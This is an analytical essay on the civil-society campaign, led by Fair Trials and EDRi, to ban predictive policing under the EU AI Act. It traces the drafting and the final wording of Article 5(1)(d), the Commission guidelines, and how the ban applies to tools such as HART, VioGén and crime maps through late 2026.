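In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a general statement on fundamental rights in the AI Act. Fair Trials and EDRi then coordinated a narrower statement on crime prediction, published on 1 March 2022. More groups signed it over time. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* gives a total of 38 signatories, and Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* lists 45. Fair Trials' *AI Act* refers to Fair Trials, EDRi and 49 others, though its list now has 52 names.

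The signatories included Human Rights Watch, Access Now, Big Brother Watch and Statewatch, along with groups representing Roma, migrants, sex workers and disabled people. Two lawyers' organisations, the European Criminal Bar Association and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, also signed. Their support mattered because defence lawyers would be the ones to challenge a risk score in court.

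The coalition wanted Article 5 to prohibit predictive and profiling systems in law enforcement and criminal justice, whether they targeted individuals, groups or areas. It also wanted people to be able to challenge the use of such systems through criminal procedure, so that someone in custody could enforce the ban quickly. It said police should never use a prediction to justify an arrest or any other action.

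Ferris said that discrimination was being "hard-wired into new age technologies" and that punishing people for predicted behaviour was "completely incompatible" with the presumption of innocence. The coalition's claim about bias had also become stronger. In September 2021, Fair Trials had called it "questionable" whether any such system could avoid discriminatory results. In the statement, the coalition said that "all such systems" would reinforce such results, but presented no new evidence.

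Signatories had different reasons for signing. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, the founder of Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, told Computer Weekly that AI should not expand into high-risk uses "unless a regulatory ecosystem is in place". She was arguing for waiting until there were proper rules, whereas Ferris held that no rules could be enough.

### A ban for people but not places

On 20 April 2022, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the MEPs in charge of the AI Act, published their draft of Parliament's position. They added predictive policing to the prohibited practices because, as a European Parliament press release put it, liberal societies cannot use technology that breaches the presumption of innocence.

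The proposed ban covered only individual risk assessments. Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* welcomed the ban the same day but objected that it left out predictions about locations and groups. Sarah Chander of EDRi argued that labelling a neighbourhood as risky has much the same effect as labelling a person, because it can expose poor and racialised communities to more discriminatory policing.

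As late as February 2023, the draft ban did not extend to places, according to Computer Weekly's *Mock crime prediction tool profiles MEPs as potential criminals*. This gap follows from the reason the two MEPs gave, the presumption of innocence, which applies only to people. Chander objected to discrimination, which can result from sending patrols to an area as easily as from scoring its residents. To extend the ban to places, Parliament therefore had to accept the argument about bias as well.

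### The online quiz

With the votes approaching, Fair Trials launched an interactive tool on 31 January 2023 that told visitors whether police software might see them as a risk. It was a quiz with a simple scoring rule, which Fair Trials' *Will predictive systems profile you as a criminal?* sets out in full:

- 0 to 3 "yes" answers: low risk;
- 4 or 5: medium risk;
- 6 to 10: high risk.

Techdirt's *Predictive Policing Makes Everyone A Suspect, Even EU Officials* paraphrases some of the questions, which covered whether the visitor had attended more than one school, had a poor credit rating, had received government benefits, belonged to a minority, or had ever witnessed a crime or spoken to the police. Fair Trials said that every question matched information that authorities in Europe use.

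The tool rated five MEPs as medium risk: Karen Melchior, Cornelia Ernst, Tiemo Wölken, Patrick Breyer and Vitanov. According to Fair Trials, Vitanov recalled his childhood in a poor neighbourhood and complained that "the algorithm profiled me as a potential criminal". Computer Weekly listed four more MEPs as having been profiled, but Fair Trials says only that those four shared the tool and supported a ban. Visitors also sent more than 1,000 emails to MEPs through the site.

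The quiz was good at showing the public what kinds of facts can count against someone. Few people would guess that a change of school or a report of a crime could raise a risk score, as both could in the Dutch systems. The quiz also let visitors see exactly how their answers produced the result, which most people with a real police score cannot do.

But Ferris went too far when he said that the quiz "shows just how unjust and discriminatory these systems are". Fair Trials chose the questions and the thresholds, and combined facts from different systems into one that no police force uses. Every "yes" counted equally, whereas a model such as HART learns from past cases how much each fact matters, and most of HART's predictors were about criminal history. The thresholds alone make a large difference. If each question had an independent 40% chance of a "yes", about 62% of visitors would be rated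 medium or high risk, but only 17% would be if "medium" began at six answers instead of four. The quiz therefore cannot show how often real systems flag innocent people, or whether they treat ethnic groups differently.

There is also little sign that the tool changed minds in Parliament. Fair Trials wrote on the tool's page that the campaign needed to persuade more MEPs, but the politicians it named all came from the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew, the Greens and the Left. Vitanov had already steered the 2021 resolution, and Melchior had already denounced predictive profiling in the debate on it. The MEPs who most needed persuading were in the EPP, and Fair Trials did not report that any of them took part.

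### The Council's position

National governments, meanwhile, were loosening the proposed rules for police. In November 2021, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) removed police "crime analytics", software that searches large data sets for patterns, from the list of high-risk systems. The common position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 still left crime analytics off the list, according to Allen & Overy's *The Council of the EU adopts an approach on the proposed AI Regulation*, and did not ban predictive policing.

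The governments also excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes another change, under which regulators would judge how significant a system's output was by whether it was "purely accessory" to the decision. The authorities behind HART and RisCanvi had always described their scores as advice to a human decision-maker, so a police force could have used this test to argue that its tool needed less regulation.

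In written comments that the Council of the EU circulated in November 2021, Belgium said the proposed definition of AI was too broad and would catch conventional software. Its examples from policing were risk assessment techniques and "intelligent" search engines for personal data, which officers already used and people did not generally consider AI. Belgium warned that the broad definition would create legal uncertainty, and asked for a balance between general rules and the needs of sectors such as law enforcement. It also wanted national security excluded because the EU treaties leave that to member states.

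Fair Trials wanted a wider definition of AI, and Belgium a narrower one, because the definition would determine whether the law covered simple scoring tools. Many of the systems in Fair Trials' report were points scores or fixed lists of criteria. Under a narrow definition, police could avoid both the high-risk duties and any ban by using simpler software, even though its effect on the person scored might be the same. Belgium's objection has some merit, since a very broad definition could turn an ordinary spreadsheet into regulated AI. But it is more about what counts as AI than about the harm, and it does not explain why police should be free to score people with older methods.

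Supporters of predictive policing also argued more directly that it can be more accurate, objective and effective than traditional policing, according to The Next Web's *Predictive policing project shows even EU lawmakers can be targets* (2023). HART's small advantage over custody officers is some evidence for the claim about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether HART reduced crime.

### The votes of 2023

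The day before the committee vote in May 2023, Fair Trials' *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law* presented the ban as a step others had already taken. New Orleans, Oakland, Santa Cruz and Pittsburgh had banned or restricted predictive policing, and Germany's constitutional court had ruled against police data analysis software. Ferris urged MEPs to prohibit "these intrusive, harmful systems".

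The two lead committees approved the ban, and the full Parliament approved it on 14 June 2023. Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on "discriminatory and unjust" predictive policing* reproduces the clause, which prohibited the sale or use of AI for "making risk assessments of natural persons or groups thereof" to assess their risk of offending or reoffending, or to predict an offence. The ban applied when the system relied on profiling, on a person's traits and characteristics, including their location, or on the past criminal behaviour of people or groups.

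This clause went well beyond the 2022 draft. It covered groups, and its reference to past criminal behaviour would have covered a system like HART even if the system did not use postcodes. The ban was also not limited to police. Its effect on place-based prediction is less certain. It clearly covered a system that scored people partly by where they lived, but a map based only on the type, place and time of past crimes, like PredPol's, does not obviously assess any person or group. Fair Trials described the clause as a ban on "predictive policing" without mentioning this doubt.

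Ferris called the committee vote "a landmark result" and asked Parliament to "finish the job". After the plenary vote, Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law* quoted him calling it "a historic result". Both times he said the ban "will protect people". This claim was premature because Parliament had only settled its position for the trilogue, where it would negotiate with governments that had not proposed a ban.

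### Who deserves the credit?

Fair Trials stressed that it had "first called for" a ban in 2021, and said that many MEPs had expressed support "following" its campaigning. The order of events does not fully support this. The civil liberties committee had already opposed crime prediction in June 2021, before Fair Trials' August submission and September report. The committee cited what American police had told MEPs more than a year earlier. Fair Trials' earlier policy paper might have reached some MEPs, but it contained no call for a general ban.

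There is better evidence that Fair Trials shaped how MEPs argued. In its August submission, Fair Trials wrote that "in essence, the very purpose of these systems" was to undermine the presumption of innocence. Its *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* records Vitanov using almost the same sentence in the October debate, along with much of the passage before it. MEPs probably also influenced Fair Trials. A statement by the German MEP Birgit Sippel, which Fair Trials used in 2023, closely follows the committee's wording from June 2021.

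The campaign may have made the most difference between April 2022 and May 2023, when the ban was extended from individuals to groups and to cover a person's location. Fair Trials had asked for a wider ban throughout, but so had EDRi and Access Now. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which the three groups drafted with four others, called for a full prohibition. MEPs then had to write and negotiate the text. In June 2022, for example, Sophie in 't Veld proposed an amendment to prohibit individual crime prediction, according to Parltrack.

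Fair Trials can reasonably claim to have supplied much of the research and to have led the coalition with EDRi, but not to have won the ban alone. On its current campaign page, it refers more modestly to "advocacy with partners across Europe". Ferris was the campaign's most visible spokesman at Fair Trials, and he consistently called for a ban in public from September 2021 onwards. His public statements do not show how much of the strategy or private lobbying was his, so his personal share of the result is unknown.

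## What the AI Act bans, and what police still use

The trilogue ended in December 2023 with a much narrower ban than the one Parliament had approved in June. According to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, the ban covered some predictions about individuals but left out geographic crime prediction. National governments had pushed hard to remove or weaken the Act's prohibitions. Fair Trials said an early Council compromise was too vague to prohibit any system then in use in Europe.

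Ferris called the outcome "disappointing". He said the partial ban was "a small victory", but that the exemptions for police and national security showed that the Act "ultimately panders to police, government and industry". The institutions had not yet published the text, so he could not know exactly what the ban covered.

### The wording of Article 5(1)(d)

The adopted clause prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system when three conditions hold:

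- the system makes risk assessments of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies;
- its purpose is to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence;
- the assessment is based "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing "their personality traits and characteristics".

The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where the term covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, including their future behaviour.

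The clause exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, detectives who find a man's fingerprints at a burglary may use software to help judge whether he took part.

A recital is a passage in the introduction to an EU law that explains the law's purpose and helps courts interpret it. Under Recital 42, the presumption of innocence requires authorities to judge people on "their actual behaviour". The characteristics it lists include nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. It also clarifies that the ban does not affect analysis that doesn't profile people, such as customs software that uses known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are. The recital does not mention discrimination,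 which had been the campaign's main reason for including places in the ban.

In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" describes what the risk assessment is based on, not who makes the final decision. An officer's signature alone therefore doesn't exempt an assessment from the ban, because it adds no new facts. This makes the article stricter than the data protection rule on solely automated decisions.

### What Parliament's version would have covered

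| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | People or groups | People |
| Reliance on profiling or traits | Any reliance | Sole reliance |
| Location | Named in the ban | Only in the recital, as place of residence |
| Past criminal behaviour | Named in the ban | Named only in the high-risk list |
| Reoffending | Named in the ban | Named only in the high-risk list |
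| Human assessment based on facts | No exception | Exception |

The addition of "solely" was probably the campaign's biggest setback. Under Parliament's wording, a police force could not have escaped the ban by combining a profile with other evidence. The removal of past criminal behaviour from the text matters almost as much, because police models such as HART rely heavily on it.

The loss of "groups" and "location" matters more for crime maps than for person-based prediction, because those words were the best argument that the ban covered crime maps. Person-based prediction is less affected because software that applies a group profile to an individual is still profiling that individual, and a home address is still a personal characteristic.

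### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* came out on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice of the EU may have the final say. The Commission gives three examples of systems that the ban probably covers:

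- a police system that predicts crimes such as terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status;
- a tax authority's system that screens all taxpayers for possible crimes using dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and inferred data;
- a police system that rates children's risk of violent and property offending partly from their links to siblings, friends and parents, and leads police to monitor them and refer them to youth care.

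The last example closely matches ProKid, the Dutch system that Fair Trials criticised in 2021, though the Commission doesn't name it. If the Commission is right, the ban covers at least one kind of system that police have used.

A system that also uses other evidence can fall outside the ban, but the Commission says this evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot evade the ban by adding a token fact. The Commission accepts several tools that Fair Trials wanted to prohibit. A judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. Prison authorities may use a profile to support a decision on early release. The Commission does not require the removal of income and employment data, which can be proxies for poverty.

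Place-based prediction is "in principle" outside the ban because it does not assess a particular person. The Commission's example is software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime to help police decide where to patrol. If a system uses an area's score to rate someone who lives there, the Commission treats it as person-based.

The ban can also apply to companies that predict crime on behalf of the police or because the law requires it, but not to a company that profiles customers only to protect its own business.

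### High-risk systems and the exemptions for police

Person-based police tools that the ban does not cover are generally classed as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes predicting who will become a victim of crime, assessing past criminal behaviour, and assessing whether someone will offend or reoffend when profiling is not the sole basis. Police must assign trained staff to oversee these tools, and those staff must be able to interpret the output, guard against automation bias and stop the system if it malfunctions.

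The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Its examples for police exclude from the high-risk category software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely, or that gives neighbourhoods "criminality scores", provided that it does not profile individuals. On this view, neither the ban nor the high-risk duties apply to such crime maps. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, therefore goes too far in concluding that any system outside the ban will be high-risk.

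The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, but police register theirs in a section the public cannot see. This exemption, one of those Ferris criticised in 2023, makes it harder for people to challenge a score they are given.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, but a system used for both national security and law enforcement must comply with it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission's guidelines do not define the boundary between the two, which is difficult to draw for counter-terrorism tools.

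### HART, the Top600 and a crime map

The Act does not apply to British police, but a force in the EU could build a tool like HART. Such a tool would clearly be an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing crimes, so its legality would depend on whether the assessment was based "solely" on profiling. On a literal reading, the ban would apply, because HART's score was based entirely on automated processing of personal data to predict behaviour, which is profiling.

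The European Commission reads the law differently. In one of its examples, police calculate a reoffending score for young suspects in detention and consider it alongside other information. The Commission classes this system as high-risk rather than prohibited, because police make the assessment after detaining someone and so already have verifiable facts linked to a crime.

This reasoning has a gap, since the facts behind an arrest concern an offence that may already have happened, while the score concerns future offences. The exception also refers to a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, which is an odd way to describe a future offence. But Annex III supports the Commission, because it lists assessments of reoffending as high-risk, and that entry would have little purpose if Article 5 banned almost all of them. A court would therefore probably allow a HART-type tool, though this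 interpretation is not settled law.

The Act defines an "AI system" as one that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Amsterdam selected people for the Top600 mainly by fixed criteria, including arrests and at least one conviction, so the list is probably outside the Act altogether, however strictly the police treat those on it. Fair Trials had wanted a broad definition of AI to prevent this. If a city used machine learning to compile the list, it could point to the convictions as good evidence that profiling was not the sole basis. That tool would probably be high-risk.

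The ban refers to "natural persons", so it does not apply to a place-based system such as the Dutch Crime Anticipation System, which scores areas. The article, the recital and the guidelines all support this reading, which makes this the most settled of the three cases. It is less clear whether the ban applies when an officer stops someone because a map marks the street as risky. The forecast then affects an individual, but the ban probably still does not apply, because the officer, not the software, connects the place with the person.

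### "New Technology, Old Injustice"

By the time these rules took effect, Ferris was working with Statewatch. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025) brought together research on Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Unlike "Automating Injustice", this report lists Ferris as an author, so its arguments are his own as well as his organisation's.

Partner groups did the national research in 2023 and 2024: Technopolice in Belgium, La Quadrature du Net in France, AlgorithmWatch in Germany and AlgoRace in Spain. They interviewed developers, officials and people affected by the systems, sent freedom-of-information requests, and studied contracts, evaluations and academic work. Authorities rejected or ignored many of the requests. Ferris and Lyall chose these countries partly because police there were known to use prediction widely, so the findings do not show how common predictive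 policing is across Europe.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office uses a person-based tool called RADAR-iTE to assess people it considers potentially violent Islamists. Assessors answer questions about the person's work, contacts, travel and mental health without meeting them. They had assessed about 800 people since 2017. Ferris and Lyall list surveillance, preventive detention for up to several months, and deportation among the consequences, but they do not separate the effects of the score from those of the suspicion that led to the assessment. The tool's name describes its analysis as "rule-based", so it may not count as AI under the Act.

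Spain's national police use a system called P3-DSS to plan patrols. In Madrid, it divided residents by nationality and calculated how much patrol time to allocate to each group based on its size in an area. The final ban does not cover a system like this because it does not assess individuals. Parliament's reference to "groups" might have given opponents an argument against it, although allocating patrols by population is not quite the same as predicting who will offend.

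VioGén, also in Spain, has a more protective purpose. It estimates the danger to people who report gender-based violence, and had assessed about 770,000 cases by September 2023. A low score may lead only to phone calls, while an extreme one can lead to patrols or monitoring of the victim's home. Officers follow the score in 95% of cases. Ferris and Lyall object that the system relies on police summaries instead of the women's own testimony. A mistake in a summary could leave someone without protection.

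Ferris and Lyall see a "clear trend" towards greater use of prediction and other data-driven systems, but their evidence on prediction is mixed. Three German states were using systems to predict crime hotspots, down from six in 2018. France's gendarmerie had dropped two such systems, and Spanish police had stopped using VeriPol, which tried to detect false crime reports. They have stronger evidence of growth in AI video surveillance. Madrid's municipal police had at least 83 AI cameras in January 2025 and planned to add 38.

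In *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), Statewatch's press release for the report, Ferris said that prediction "has its roots in colonialism" and that "these systems must be banned". The report goes further and supports a prohibition on "all uses of AI and algorithms" in law enforcement and criminal justice. In 2021, Fair Trials wanted to ban prediction, profiling and risk assessment but would have allowed other tools with safeguards. Taken literally, the report's ban would cover software that sorts child abuse images or matches bullets to guns. The national research, which is mostly about prediction and surveillance, does not support a ban that wide.

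Ferris and Lyall also turned from Brussels to national parliaments and city councils, and asked them to pass their own bans. Where there is no ban, they want testing before use, public information about each system, and a way for people to seek redress.

### Is the ban meaningless?

Ferris and Lyall argue that the exception for human assessment "effectively renders the ban meaningless", because police can always say that their software only supports an officer. This overlooks the requirement that the officer's assessment already be based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, which police cannot meet just by saying that a human was involved.

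Their prediction that "many if not all" of the systems they studied would remain legal is more persuasive. Elsewhere in the report, they write that most data-based police systems in Europe do not use AI and that the guidelines exclude place-based prediction from the ban. These two gaps may protect more existing systems than the exception does.

But their report also includes some evidence that the Act had an effect. KeyCrime, the Italian company behind Delia, went into liquidation and blamed financial uncertainty caused by the Act, including the possibility of a ban. This evidence is weak, because a failing company has an obvious reason to blame regulation, but it suggests that the law can discourage developers before any court applies it.

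The case for a narrow ban is that some predictions are useful. The European Commission says predictions can make police more efficient, especially where resources are scarce, and help prevent offences, but it warns that they can also reinforce bias. Lawrence Sherman, who helped lead the HART project, argued in 2010 that evidence-based policing would let governments fund what works and stop paying for what does not. A narrow ban protects people with no factual link to a crime, while letting authorities use tools for decisions they have to make anyway. Without VioGén's scores, for example, police would still have to decide which victims to protect.

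This defence works only if someone checks that the tools are accurate and fair. The Commission's example of a useful system is OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch justice ministry instructed the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it, after an investigation found that the algorithm misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year.

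### The law in late 2026

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. By early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced enforcement action over the practices Article 5 prohibits. This is little evidence that police were complying. Police do not have to list their tools publicly. People who suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, but Ferris and Lyall note that the Act does not oblige the authority to offer them a remedy.

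In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not suspend the existing prohibitions.

The most important change for police is a delay to the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to law enforcement from 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to adapt existing systems, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities not being ready.

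The delay weakens the case for the narrow ban, which depended on risky but legal tools having to meet strict conditions. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a police force can argue that its tool is legal because it is high-risk rather than banned, and still not have to meet the high-risk duties. Data protection law and national law still apply.

In Germany, national law may be a more important limit than the AI Act. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says police data-analysis tools are generally high-risk AI. The federal government and the states are writing their own rules for these tools, and Pfeffer says many questions about their constitutional limits remain open.
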